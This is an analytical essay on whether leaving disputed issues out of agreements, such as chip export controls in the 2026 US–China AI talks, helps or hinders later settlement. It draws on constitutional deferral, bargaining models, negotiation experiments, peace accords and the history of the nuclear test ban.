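# Setting Divisive Issues Aside in AI Safety Diplomacy: Does It Help or Harm Later Agreement?

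## What it means to set an issue aside, and how to judge the result

Setting an issue aside, or bracketing it, means deliberately leaving a disputed question out of an agreement so that the parties can agree on the rest. Negotiators have long done this in arms control, trade and climate talks, and they now do it in AI safety diplomacy, where governments try to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence through talks. The United States and China provided an example in 2026. After a summit in Beijing in May, China announced a dialogue between the two governments on AI, while the US trade representative said that the leaders had not discussed American export controls on advanced chips, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS. The chip dispute continued, and Washington issued tighter chip rules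 on the day in November that President Trump left for Asia to meet President Xi, as Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. Later that week the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

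Does leaving the chip dispute out of the talks make it easier or harder to settle later? The same question arises for any agreement that sets an issue aside, and it is hard to answer, partly because "setting aside" covers several different practices.

### Forms of the tactic

In a deferral, the parties state that they will decide the issue later. The drafters of Iraq's 2005 constitution did this with oil revenue, leaving much of the scheme for sharing it to a future law. In a freeze, the parties shelve the issue indefinitely without promising to decide it later, and each keeps its legal position, as states with territorial claims in Antarctica did in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959. A carve-out excludes a subject from an agreement's scope. For instance, Washington and Beijing have proposed tariff cuts on some $30 billion of each other's goods, covering what AsiaOne describes as non-strategic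 imports.

Constructive ambiguity works differently, because the issue stays in the text. The parties word it so vaguely that each can read its own position into it. Israel and Jordan did this with water in their 1994 peace treaty. Fischhendler (2008), in *Ambiguity in Transboundary Environmental Dispute Resolution*, found that the negotiators wrote in several kinds of ambiguity on purpose, in a setting of unequal power, high uncertainty and high costs to sovereignty. Some of the vague wording let each government present the treaty differently at home, which defused domestic opposition. Other passages left room to adjust the water shares in a future crisis without renegotiating the treaty. (An incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do while disagreeing about why, is a relative of these forms.)

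The difference between deferral and ambiguity matters when judging whether negotiators set an issue aside. In *Deciding not to decide*, the legal scholars Ginsburg and Dixon (2011) studied this difference in national constitutions, where drafters often write that a matter shall be regulated "by law", which leaves it to a future legislature. Such a clause shows that the drafters knew about the question and wanted somebody to answer it. Vague wording may show the same thing, or only that the drafters preferred not to face the question. Silence is even weaker evidence, because it can mean that the drafters left the matter to others, never thought of it, or were content with existing practice. When the text is silent, showing that negotiators set an issue aside therefore requires evidence from outside it, such as drafting records or a statement like the trade representative's about chips.

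Deferrals also differ in whether they require the legislature to act or merely permit it to. Ginsburg and Dixon examined 81 clauses on voting qualifications and found that 58 required later legislation. In 64, the drafters limited what the legislature could decide. So drafters who postpone a question often settle part of it.

### What can become of an omitted issue

Setting an issue aside can lead to roughly four outcomes. The parties may settle the issue later, or they may contain it, leaving it unsettled without damage to the agreement around it. It may become entrenched, meaning harder to settle than when they set it aside. Or it may return as a crisis that threatens the agreement itself. Ginsburg and Dixon's constitutional cases include examples of each, though some fit better than others.

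An issue that was set aside counts as settled when the parties later decide its substance and apply that decision. Postponing it again or forming a committee does not count. Iraq's constitution called for a review committee that would propose amendments within four months. Forming the committee took nearly a year, and by 2011 its proposals were stuck in parliament. Australia is a clearer example of settlement. Its federal constitution left voting qualifications and election procedures to the new parliament and set interim rules for both. Parliament passed a franchise law one year after federation but took seventeen years to pass an electoral law. Ginsburg and Dixon judge that the long wait had no practical consequence, because the interim rules filled the gap.

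A later settlement can still disappoint the party that agreed to wait. At the American constitutional convention of 1787, southern delegates accepted broad congressional power over commerce in exchange for a twenty-year bar on federal interference with the slave trade. Some scholars think these delegates expected population growth in the southwest to let them control the outcome by the time the bar expired, but the growth went to the northwest.

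Containment is harder to document because much of the evidence is that certain things did not happen. The signs to look for are that the parties keep carrying out what they agreed, do not change the facts of the dispute to their own advantage, and keep the dispute out of their other dealings. Brazil's 1988 constitution is a borderline case. One observer calculated that it needed 314 new laws and 56 complementary acts to take full effect, and a fragmented Congress left many of the questions undecided. The constitution has lasted, but courts, the executive and state governments settled some of the open questions, which the drafters had not intended.

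Showing that a dispute has become entrenched requires comparing what the parties would have accepted at the start with what they would accept now. The dispute's age alone is not enough. *The Path to Intractability*, by the political scientist Hassner, describes how territorial disputes can become entrenched. As they age, people come to see the land as an indivisible whole, its boundaries become more sharply defined, and substitutes for it become harder to find. Iraq's oil law is a more material example. By 2011 parliament had still not passed one, and the Kurdish region had asserted the authority to make its own, so any national law would have to deal with a rival claim that had developed during the delay.

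Blaming a crisis on an omitted issue requires evidence that the omission contributed to the crisis, not just that it came first. Afghanistan's 1964 constitution allowed for political parties, but the law needed to establish them never came into force. Ginsburg and Dixon argue that the lack of parties deepened gridlock in the legislature and so contributed to a coup nine years later. This explanation is plausible, but many other causes could have contributed over those nine years.

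Such verdicts apply only to a particular issue at a particular date. An observer in 1910 would have had to call Australia's electoral procedures contained rather than settled. Iraq's parliament failed to pass an oil law but passed a basic election law in 2009, so questions postponed under the same constitution had different outcomes.

### Why later failure proves little

Negotiators settle the issues they can and set aside the harder ones. Even if most of the issues they had ever set aside were still unsettled decades later, that would not show that setting an issue aside makes it harder to settle.

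Suppose negotiators face 100 disputes, 80 easy and 20 hard. Each easy dispute has a 90 percent chance of being settled and each hard one a 20 percent chance, whether negotiators take it up now or later. If they take up the easy disputes now and postpone the hard ones, they will settle about 90 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second, even though postponement did not change any dispute's chance of settlement.

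The bias can also run the other way. Ginsburg and Dixon expect drafters to defer two kinds of question. Some have such high stakes that agreement is impossible. Others have such low stakes that nobody wants to risk the larger bargain over them, or involve figures that will go out of date. Their data on 981 constitutions are consistent with this. About 59 percent of the texts left at least one of 120 listed topics to ordinary law, and the most common of these topics included qualifications for citizenship, which can bear on national identity, and legislators' salaries. A high rate of later settlement in such a sample might mean only that many of the deferred questions were minor.

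The same caution applies to Ginsburg and Dixon's estimate of the risk that a constitution would end in any given period. Controlling for wealth, democracy, ethnic division and other features, they found that constitutions with more "by law" clauses tended to last longer. The hazard ratio was 0.95, which, if read as the ratio for each additional clause, means about a 5 percent lower risk per clause. This is evidence against the view that leaving questions undecided generally weakens an agreement. But trust among drafters may explain both why they left questions open and why their constitutions lasted, and the model omits political shocks. It also measures whether the whole text survived, not whether anyone ever answered the postponed question. Ginsburg and Dixon suspect that very heavy deferral shortens a constitution's life.

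The result is also harder to apply to diplomacy because a constitution creates a legislature that can later decide the postponed issues by majority vote, and often a court that can press it to do so. Two governments that set an issue aside usually have neither, and each can veto a later agreement.

Better evidence comes from judging how hard a dispute was before anyone postponed it. Hassner holds that one can forecast how strongly a young territorial dispute will resist resolution from how people see the territory's integrity, boundaries and value at the outset, and from whether physical constraints limit expansion and settlement into it. If both factors made a dispute hard to resolve from the beginning, its later persistence is weak evidence that negotiators were wrong to postpone it. Hassner also regards the moment of resolution as largely a matter of chance and outside events. If that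 is right, a late resolution doesn't prove that waiting helped.

Another way to judge the result is to track what changed in a single dispute while it was set aside. New settlements, investments or laws that make compromise harder suggest that delay did harm. A later failure to agree does not, by itself, suggest this. Dixon and Issacharoff (2016) warn of cases in which "delay simply postpones an inevitable conflict" in *Living to Fight Another Day*, an article on courts that put off confrontations with governments. In those cases the delay may have been useless, but it did not cause the conflict.

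### Compared with what?

Comparing a partial agreement with a complete one, as critics tend to do, is fair only if a complete agreement was available. If the negotiators had insisted on settling every issue, they might have got a complete agreement, a bad compromise on the disputed point, or no agreement at all.

Ginsburg and Dixon take Kenya's 2010 constitution as a lesson in the danger of deciding high-stakes questions instead of setting them aside. Neither the previous constitution nor the first draft of the new one mentioned abortion. Members of parliament then inserted a strict prohibition, and the expert committee in charge of the text widened the exceptions. Churches mobilised for a "no" vote in the referendum, and members of the US Congress attacked their own government's support for the drafting. Abortion became the biggest topic of the public debate, and in the spring many observers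 feared that the whole constitution would fail.

The constitution still passed with 67 percent of the vote, so insisting on a clause about abortion did not prevent its approval. We can only guess how much wider the margin would have been if the text had been silent on the issue. The experts' clause also permitted abortion where "any other written law" allowed it, which left part of the question to later legislators.

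A little algebra shows what the comparison turns on. Let A be the value of the part that the parties can agree on, and B the value of settling the disputed issue. If they insist on everything, they get both with probability q and otherwise nothing, so the expected value is q(A + B). If they set the issue aside, they get A for certain and B later with probability p, which is worth A + pB. Setting aside is then the better choice when

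A(1 − q) > B(q − p).

If postponement does not lower the chance of settling the issue, so that p is at least as large as q, setting it aside is always better. The tactic can therefore be worse only if entrenchment, or something else, makes p lower than q. Even if postponement ruled out a later settlement (p = 0), setting the issue aside would still be better whenever A/B is greater than q/(1 − q). With a one-in-four chance of getting the full package, for example, the agreed part would only need to be worth more than a third as much as the disputed part.

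The formula leaves out two things. A postponed issue that returns as a crisis can do more harm than the loss of B, since it may also destroy A. And negotiators who fail to get everything can often still agree to the smaller deal, so insisting on everything does not always put all of A at risk. The formula is mostly useful for finding where people disagree. Two people who disagree about a partial agreement may differ about q, p, or the value of the agreed part, and each calls for different evidence.

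In the US–China case, the complete package would presumably be a trade in which Washington eases its chip export controls and Beijing accepts stronger safety measures. Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, argued that Washington should reject any such trade, as it had in 2024. If American officials agree with Carnegie, q is close to zero, and the realistic alternative to talks that exclude chips is no talks.

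### Counting partial success

The value A should be counted separately, because interim cooperation can be worth having even if nobody ever settles the omitted issue. Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. If the channel keeps an accident from turning into a confrontation, it will have been worth creating whatever happens to the chip rules. Some benefits don't require agreement. Former US officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that the talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that technical experts should use the dialogue to share methods for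 testing models and reducing risks rather than to negotiate, and that neither side's precautions should be conditional on the other's.

On that view, talks succeed if each government learns something it can use, even if they don't resolve the chip dispute. Talks can fail even by this modest standard. When American and Chinese officials met on AI in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy officials who wanted the export controls lifted. The Carnegie Endowment judged that the meeting produced no meaningful progress. Holding a meeting is therefore not enough to count as partial success. Anyone judging the talks has to identify a specific result, such as a warning passed on, a test adopted or a misunderstanding cleared up, and then weigh it against any harm the arrangement did by making the omitted dispute worse.

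## How removing an issue changes a bargain

Two governments will normally sign an agreement only if each prefers it to having none. Negotiation analysts call the set of terms that pass this test the zone of possible agreement. Its size depends on which issues the governments negotiate, and negotiators have some choice about that. In *Negotiation arithmetic*, Sebenius (1983) used a variety of international cases to examine what happens when negotiators add or subtract an issue. Either move can create a zone of possible agreement, or shrink or destroy an existing one. Some of these moves leave both sides better off, while others help only the more powerful side. Sebenius also warned that these moves can go wrong in practice, because issues can have unforeseen connections and because handling more of them takes more information and effort.

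### Three invented bargains

The table shows three invented bargains between governments A and B. In each pair of payoffs, the first number is A's gain and the second is B's. If they sign nothing, each gets 0.

| Effect of removing the other issue | Safety measures | Other issue | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a deal possible | (3, 2) | (4, −6) on A's terms, (−6, 4) on B's | (7, −4) or (−3, 6) |
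| Makes a deal impossible | (5, −1) | (−2, 4) | (3, 3) |
| Leaves a larger total out of reach | (3, 2) | (−2, 4) | (1, 6) |

In the top row, both governments gain from the safety measures, but whoever gives way on the other issue loses more than safety is worth to it. If they insist on settling both, each refuses the other's terms. They can sign if they drop the disputed issue, and a compromise might also work if the issue allows one. With terms halfway between the two positions, each side would lose 1, and the whole package would be worth (2, 1). Both could accept that, but both would do better with safety alone.

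Disagreement over deep seabed mining did similar damage to the UN convention on the law of the sea. Negotiators kept the subject in the text without resolving their differences over it. According to the International Seabed Authority (2022), the body that regulates such mining, this was the main reason the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and other industrialised states rejected the convention. Governments resolved these differences only in 1994, with a further agreement that significantly changed the mining rules. Dropping the subject at the start might not have worked either, because many developing countries wanted a share of the proceeds from mining, and some might have refused a convention that left mining out.

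The middle row shows the opposite case. The safety measures leave B slightly worse off, so B won't sign them alone, and A won't sign the other part alone. Signing both gives each side 3. Negotiators call this logrolling, where each side gives way on the issue it cares less about in return for the one it cares more about. Here, taking the harder issue off the agenda also removes B's only reason to agree to the easier one.

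The bottom row is more awkward, because removing the issue looks harmless. Both sides gain from safety alone, and both would also gain from the package. But once they have signed the safety measures, A already has its 3, and settling the other issue would reduce that to 1. B has nothing left in this bargain to offer in return. The two governments end up with a total of 5 instead of 7, and B bears the whole loss, since A is better off than it would have been with the package. B could refuse to sign the safety measures until the other issue is settled, but if A held out, B would lose the 2 it would have gained from safety alone. Trade talks provide real examples of leverage lost by settling one issue first. The other issue could still be settled later, because settling it is worth 4 to B and takes only 2 from A, but B would have to offer something worth between 2 and 4 from outside the original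 bargain.

The disagreement about leaving chips out of the US–China talks is partly about which row fits. The Carnegie Endowment's advice to reject any trade of chips for safety measures makes sense if Washington would lose more by accepting Beijing's terms on chips than it would gain on safety, as in the top row. MacCarthy and Schonander's proposal that neither side make its precautions conditional on the other's assumes that safety measures are worth having for each side on its own. The 2024 Geneva meeting is some evidence against that assumption. China sent officials who wanted the export controls lifted, as one would expect from a government in B's position in the middle row, but also from one that valued the safety talks and was trying to get something extra for them.

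All three examples assume that the value of one issue doesn't depend on how the parties settle the other. Druckman and Wagner, in *The Role of Issues in Negotiation*, distinguish substantive links between issues from tactical ones, which negotiators make for bargaining purposes. Chips and AI safety may have a substantive link. If a government needs to know where the advanced chips are to check that the other side is keeping a safety promise, a safety agreement is worth less without a settlement on chips than with one. Simply adding up the values of the issues would then overstate the value of the partial deal.

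### A rule for deciding whether to defer

The earlier comparison between a partial agreement and a complete one left out time, and it left out the harm that a dispute can do while it waits. With both included, a government should defer the contested issue if

Vs + d·p1·Vc − L > p0·(Vs + Vc).

The terms have these meanings:

- Vs is the value of the part that the parties can agree on now, here the safety measures.
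- Vc is the value of settling the contested issue.
- p0 is the chance of getting both parts now by insisting on both.
- p1 is the chance of settling the contested issue later, after signing the safety measures.
- d is the discount on a later settlement. If d is 0.8, a settlement that comes later is worth 80 percent of what it would be worth today.
- L is the interim loss, meaning the extra harm that deferral causes while the contested issue stays open.

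The rule assumes that the partial deal is certain if the government wants it, and that a government that insists on everything and fails gets nothing.

Suppose that Vs is 10, Vc is 30, d is 0.8, p1 is 0.1 and p0 is 0.2. Insisting on everything is worth 0.2 × 40, or 8. Deferral is worth 10 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 30, or 12.4, minus the interim loss. If L is 3, deferral is worth 9.4 and is the better choice. If L is 8, it is worth 4.4 and the government should insist. Doubling the chance of a later settlement to 0.2 would then raise the value of deferral only to 6.8, which is still less than 8. In this example, the interim loss affects the choice more than the chance of a later settlement does.

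L is easy to overstate, however, because it should include only the loss that deferral adds. Suppose the government loses 8 if the dispute stays open. If it insists on settling everything, it has an 80 percent chance of failing and leaving the dispute open anyway, which is an expected loss of 6.4. Deferral adds only the remaining 1.6, and with L at 1.6 it is clearly the better choice. For L to reach 8, the partial deal itself would have to make the dispute worse, for instance by relieving the pressure to settle it. Critics of a partial agreement therefore need to show how much harm deferral adds, not just that the omitted dispute is harmful.

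The comparison also assumes that the partial deal is certain. With L at 3, deferring is worth 9.4 and insisting is worth 8, so if partial talks can also fail and leave nothing behind, deferring is better only when they have at least an 85 percent chance of success. Because the values belong to one party, two governments can both apply the rule correctly and disagree. In the bottom row of the table, A should always want to defer, since it only loses from the other issue. B should insist on the package if it expects no later settlement and thinks the chance of getting the package is better than one in three.

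The hardest term to estimate is probably p1. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, gives a reason to be cautious about raising the estimate when the first agreement works well. He distinguishes agreements that neither party can gain by breaking alone, such as procedures for notifying other countries of nuclear accidents, from agreements in which each party would like to cheat while the others comply. The second kind needs some threat of punishment. Downs expects new institutions to begin with the first kind, because these agreements are easier to reach while mistrust is high. The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 looks like one of them. If both governments use it faithfully for years, that will be only weak evidence that they could keep a bargain on chips or on limits to dangerous AI systems, where either might gain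 by cheating.

### Agreeing before the winners are known

Waiting can also lower p1 because the parties find out who stands to lose. Suppose that under a proposed rule, whichever of two countries ends up leading in some technology would gain 6 and the other would lose 4. If each thinks it has an even chance of leading, each expects to gain 1, and both can sign. Once one of them is ahead, the other knows it would lose 4, so it refuses, even though the rule would still produce a total gain of 2.

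The political scientist Oran Young included this sort of uncertainty in his account of how governments create international institutions. *The politics of international regime formation* (International Organization, 1989) dealt mainly with natural resources and the environment. Young thought that the standard bargaining models assumed negotiators knew more than they did. Governments that set up lasting rules usually can't tell how the rules will affect them years later, which gives them a reason to choose arrangements they would find acceptable in a range of positions. On this argument, deferring an issue loses an opportunity for agreement, because the parties learn more about their own positions while they wait.

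How much this matters for AI depends on the issue. In the chip dispute, Washington controls the exports, and both governments already have a good idea of who would gain if it loosened its restrictions, so there is little useful uncertainty left to preserve. The argument is stronger for rules about systems that neither country has built yet, provided neither is confident of building them first. A government that is sure it will win has no reason to accept a rule designed to protect the loser, even if its confidence is misplaced.

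One complication is that governments that are unsure about the future may keep their options open. In *Rational Design in Motion*, Thompson studied the negotiations behind the climate regime to see whether uncertainty leads to flexible institutions. He found considerable support for the idea, but also significant behaviour and outcomes that didn't fit it. If uncertainty leads governments to write loose rules, they may agree early and still leave the hard question open.

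Second, time can make concessions easier. Downs argues that changes in technology and relative prices often change governments' positions more than discussion does. By his account, the United States could take a leading role in strengthening the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals partly because its major producers had quickly developed substitutes. The commission that protects the north-east Atlantic from pollution likewise found it easier to ban oil-based drilling fluids after water-based ones became available. A dispute may therefore become easier to settle if a substitute emerges for whatever the parties are fighting over, but harder if they mainly learn over time which of them has more to lose.

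### Experiments on one issue at a time

In laboratory experiments, researchers set the agenda, so they can compare agendas on disputes of similar difficulty. This avoids the bias that comes from negotiators postponing the harder issues.

*Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2023) provides the most detailed example. In the main part of the experiment, 510 participants at the University of Valencia bargained in pairs, for money, over three items. A computer randomly set each item's value to the buyer and cost to the seller. On average only half of the items were worth trading, so the pairs had to work out which to leave out as well as agree on prices. Some pairs could make offers on any combination of items, while others had to bargain over each item separately. The researchers also varied what participants knew. Some knew only their own values, some also knew the total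 gain available, and some knew everything.

When participants knew the total but not the other side's values, pairs that could combine items traded 72 percent of the items that offered small gains, compared with 54 percent for pairs that had to go item by item. The whole difference came from negotiations in which at least two items were worth trading, as expected, since bundling requires at least two. Under the other two conditions, bundling made no clear difference. It also had no clear effect on the total value of the deals. Pairs in all six versions of the experiment captured between 75 and 82 percent of the available gains, and the differences between versions were not statistically significant. A diplomat could fairly conclude that separating issues puts the smaller deals at risk, but it would be a stretch to conclude that it generally wastes a lot of value.

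Even participants who could combine items usually started with single-item offers. Bochet and colleagues advise negotiators to resist this "natural tendency to 'start simple'", because after the first trade the bargainers no longer know how much value remains in the rest. The advice is sensible in theory, but the researchers didn't test it by making some pairs begin with bundles. They also found a drawback to bundles. Among participants who knew the total gain, the average single-item offer would have given the proposer about 52 percent of it, while the average offer on all three items would have given the proposer about 78 percent. Bargainers lowered these demands over several rounds, so packages took longer to agree. Governments with a long list of issues may have the same trouble, and they have fewer chances to make another offer.

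The same experiment gives mixed support to the idea that ignorance can help. For items with large gains, pairs that knew only their own values reached agreement 91 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for fully informed pairs. Better-informed participants were more inclined to hold out, and they argued, in effect, over whether an equal split was fair. For items with small gains, however, the less-informed pairs agreed 57 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for the fully informed. These results are related to Young's argument but do not test it, because the participants always knew what a deal was worth to themselves, whereas Young's negotiators are unsure of this.

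Earlier work also supports negotiating issues as a package. In *Negotiation in small groups*, Mannix, Thompson and Bazerman (1989) had groups of three negotiate over three issues, either one at a time or together. Groups that took the issues one at a time were less likely to reach mutually beneficial agreements, and those that also used majority rule reached significantly less beneficial agreements than all the others. The majority-rule result has little bearing on talks between two governments, since neither can outvote the other.

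Low trust between Washington and Beijing is not by itself a reason to negotiate issues one at a time. Yao, Brett and colleagues (2021) found that, among senior managers, low-trust negotiators made offers covering several issues more often than high-trust ones did. Their meta-analysis also found that frequent use of such offers predicted higher joint gains, even after they controlled for how much information the parties shared. The other side can reveal its priorities by how it reacts to a multi-issue offer, without having to state them.

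*Structuring success* (2026) reports two experiments on how negotiators can divide up a long agenda. When there were many issues, negotiators who grouped them into smaller packages did better than those who dealt with everything at once. In the second experiment, this advantage appeared only if the packages stayed open until the final agreement. Negotiators who closed a package early could no longer trade a concession in it for one elsewhere. For diplomats, then, when they sign matters more than the order in which they discuss issues. Two governments could discuss safety first and chips second and lose little, as long as they didn't commit themselves on safety before discussing chips. But they would then have no safety agreement until they settled chips, which is a real drawback if that takes ten years.

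None of these experiments can settle whether setting an issue aside works in diplomacy. The Valencia bargainers finished within minutes, and no item became more expensive while it was set aside. They were also anonymous and changed partners every round, so an early deal couldn't build trust for a later one. The experiments are therefore good evidence on what bargainers lose by splitting up a bargain, but almost no evidence on the main benefit supporters of partial deals hope for.

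### Partial deals in peace talks

Supporters make that case most fully about civil wars. IFIT's *Partial Agreements* (2023), written for practitioners, objects to applying the rule that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed" uncritically. It argues that conditions seldom allow a comprehensive settlement, and that several limited agreements may sometimes do more to reduce a conflict.

Madhav Joshi, Matthew Hauenstein and Jason Quinn examined 51 types of provision in 42 comprehensive peace agreements and 236 partial ones, which dealt with anything from ceasefires to constitutional reform. Their results appear in the University of Notre Dame's *Partial peace deals may facilitate comprehensive accords, offering roadmap for policymakers, practitioners*. Parties that had signed more partial agreements later carried out more of the comprehensive one. It was generally better to pursue more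 partial agreements even if the talks took longer, but long talks that produced none never did better than short ones. Joshi suggests that partial deals let the parties test particular measures, lock in progress and signal that they are serious.

The university reports the direction of these associations but not their size. Researchers can measure how well parties carried out a comprehensive agreement only where there was one, so a peace process that produced six partial deals and then collapsed doesn't count against partial deals. Some parties may also have trusted each other more from the start, which could explain why they both signed more partial deals and kept the final one. The finding is encouraging for processes that reach a comprehensive agreement, but it leaves open whether partial deals make success more likely. It also concerns the final agreement as a whole, so it doesn't show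 what happened to the particular issue that negotiators had postponed.

Colombia shows why the missing cases matter. In *The Limited Impact of Partial Peace Agreements*, Joshi counts 36 partial agreements there since the 1980s and concludes that they were not enough to end armed conflict or build a lasting peace, though he thinks they helped build trust among the signatories. But Colombia had several armed groups, and a deal with one doesn't bind the others, so its record may be a poor guide to talks between two parties. Cases without a final settlement may also be getting more common. According to *Disaggregated mediation* (2025), comprehensive peace agreements have become less frequent, and international mediators now concentrate on local talks and discussions of specific issues.

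A partial agreement can be precise about what it covers. *Ambiguous Provisions of Peace Agreements* (Foday-Musa, 2026) describes Sierra Leone's 1996 Abidjan accord, which was meant to end a civil war, as too vague to carry out. Drawing on 40 interviews, Foday-Musa concludes that the accord's imprecise provisions weakened trust, let each side interpret them differently and gave opportunities to people who wanted the peace to fail. This is only one accord, and people interviewed decades later may blame the wording for a collapse that had other causes. Still, the case suggests that negotiators who can't agree on a subject may do better to leave it out than to cover it in ambiguous language.

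### Do shallow treaties deepen?

Negotiators can also postpone a dispute by bringing in as many countries as possible under soft obligations, which they hope to strengthen later. C2ES's *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes* reports that few international regimes start out fully formed, and that most become broader and deeper as the parties gain confidence in one another. This description fits many well-known regimes, but regimes that grew are more likely to become well known than those that stalled, so these examples are weak evidence of how often a shallow start leads to stronger commitments.

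Downs reported a test in 1998 and developed the argument with Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom in a 2000 article. The test drew on 50 environmental agreements that the United States had signed. At signing, fourteen of them had all the features that advocates of the gradual approach recommend: very wide membership, undemanding commitments, decisions by near-unanimity, and no coercive enforcement. Another seven started with fewer members and much stronger enforcement, and admitted other countries later. The researchers then estimated the depth of each agreement, meaning how much it had changed its members' behaviour since they signed it.

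The median small, strongly enforced agreement was 53 percent deeper than the median broad, soft one. Nearly a third of the broad agreements appeared to have achieved nothing. The small agreements had increased their membership by an average of 308 percent, which would take a treaty from six members to about 24. Downs infers that it may be easier to add members to a strict agreement than to deepen a broad one.

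He also suggests why deepening is hard. The more an agreement demands, the more a member can gain by cheating, and the more the others will want a way to punish cheating. Across all 50 agreements, depth and strength of enforcement correlated at 0.74. Countries that joined because the rules were soft may then refuse to add enforcement, and under near-unanimity they can block it. World trade rules are a partial counterexample, because they were loosely enforced and still deepened, though only when members were ready to strengthen enforcement as well. For years, a government that lost a trade dispute could veto the ruling against it. In the Uruguay Round of negotiations, governments abolished this veto at the same time as they reduced many trade barriers.

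The treaty comparison has serious weaknesses as evidence about postponement. It covers only 21 agreements, and Downs calls the depth scale crude. More importantly, governments may choose soft commitments for problems on which they can't agree to anything stronger, which would make the broad and soft treaties look worse than they are. Downs found that the difference in depth remained after controlling for the number of members, but treaties of the same size can deal with problems of very different difficulty. The growth figures are also flawed because a treaty that starts with nearly every country can't quadruple its membership.

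Despite these objections, the seven stricter treaties show that countries do sometimes join such agreements, since a few examples are enough to establish that. Some advocates of soft beginnings had argued that strong enforcement would stop a regime from growing and that countries would be reluctant to join an agreement they hadn't helped to write. Nobody knows which approach would have achieved more on the same problem. The chance that a soft treaty will deepen is also unknown, because nobody can say how many of those 14 problems would have got a stronger treaty if negotiators had held out for one.

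The founders of the strict treaties also avoided disagreement differently, by leaving out reluctant countries, whereas the United States and China leave an issue out of their talks. Downs accepts that excluding countries helps little when the agreement needs them. In his example, developing countries that agreed among themselves to ban research on missile defences would gain almost nothing. An agreement on the most capable AI systems that left out either the United States or China would have much the same problem.

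## What negotiators can learn while a dispute waits

The bargainers in Valencia had only minutes, so none could learn more about a difficult item before returning to it, but governments that set an issue aside often have years. Supporters of waiting argue that governments can use the time to develop ways of checking compliance and to find out whether the other side keeps its promises, making the dispute easier to settle. If they are right, p1, the chance of a later settlement, rises during the delay. Negotiations over nuclear tests and chemical and biological weapons have gone on long enough to show when this happens.

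### Three inspections or seven

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents. Radioactive fallout from the tests caused protests around the world. In late 1958 the three governments paused testing and began negotiating a ban on all tests.

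Underground tests were the main difficulty. On a seismograph, a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake, so Washington wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Moscow said the West wanted to send in spies. The two sides then spent years haggling over how many annual inspections to allow on Soviet territory.

| Date | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
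| Summer 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | as few as 12 | 3 |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

The February figures come from a chronology in Time, and the others from Burr and Montford. Moscow withdrew its offer of inspections in November 1961. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev restored it in a letter of 19 December 1962, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five inspections a year if the two sides could agree on how to conduct them, so in the end they were only a few inspections apart.

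Part of the gap may have come from a mistake. American officials arrived at 20 by proposing to inspect a fifth of the unidentified tremors above a certain size, implying about 100 a year. After some underground tests in 1958, US Air Force analysts had concluded that earthquakes easily confused with explosions were much more common than scientists had thought. Their estimate for small Soviet earthquakes was far too high. Soviet negotiators rightly challenged it, but the work was so secret that the Americans took several years to find the error. To take hypothetical numbers, the same rule would have required only ten inspections if there had been 50 unidentified tremors, and three if there had been 15. In this way, better data could narrow a dispute without either side changing its principles.

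Other parts of the dispute had little to do with seismology. President Eisenhower had valued inspections partly for getting observers into a closed society. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered that the Soviet Union was "in a relatively weak position". The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued in April 1963 that the United States could keep its lead in nuclear weapons only by testing in all environments. Perfect instruments would have removed the official reason for inspections, and with it Khrushchev's worry about inspectors, but the Chiefs would still have wanted to test.

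Negotiators finally left underground tests out of the ban, which removed the need for inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. They then took only 12 days in Moscow to agree on the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which bans tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. In the preamble, the three governments said they would keep negotiating to end all tests, so they had deferred the question of underground tests.

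### Better detection and an unfinished treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union kept testing but moved nearly all their tests underground. By the usual public tallies, they held about 520 tests through 1962 and about 1,220 from 1963 until they stopped in the early 1990s. France and China refused to sign the treaty and together held more than 70 further tests in the atmosphere.

Detection improved a great deal during those years. In 1958 a conference of experts estimated that a network of 170 control posts would detect 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could share seismic data. Seismologists from both Cold War blocs and neutral countries took part and ran large international trials in 1984 and 1991. Because the group's task was purely technical, it could keep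 working through long periods when governments were not negotiating a ban. By 2003, according to Burr and Montford, monitors had a high probability of detecting any test above one kiloton.

Negotiators drew on this work when they wrote the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996. A third trial by the Group of Scientific Experts became the prototype for the treaty's network of 321 monitoring stations, and the treaty also provides for on-site inspections. Negotiators had now agreed on an answer to the question that had blocked a full ban in 1963. The end of the Cold War also helped, but without better seismology they would have had much less to put in the treaty.

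The treaty has still not entered into force. By September 2026, 179 states had ratified it, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), but it can take effect only when all 44 named states with nuclear reactors have done so. These include the United States, whose Senate rejected the treaty in 1999; China, which has signed but not ratified it; and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

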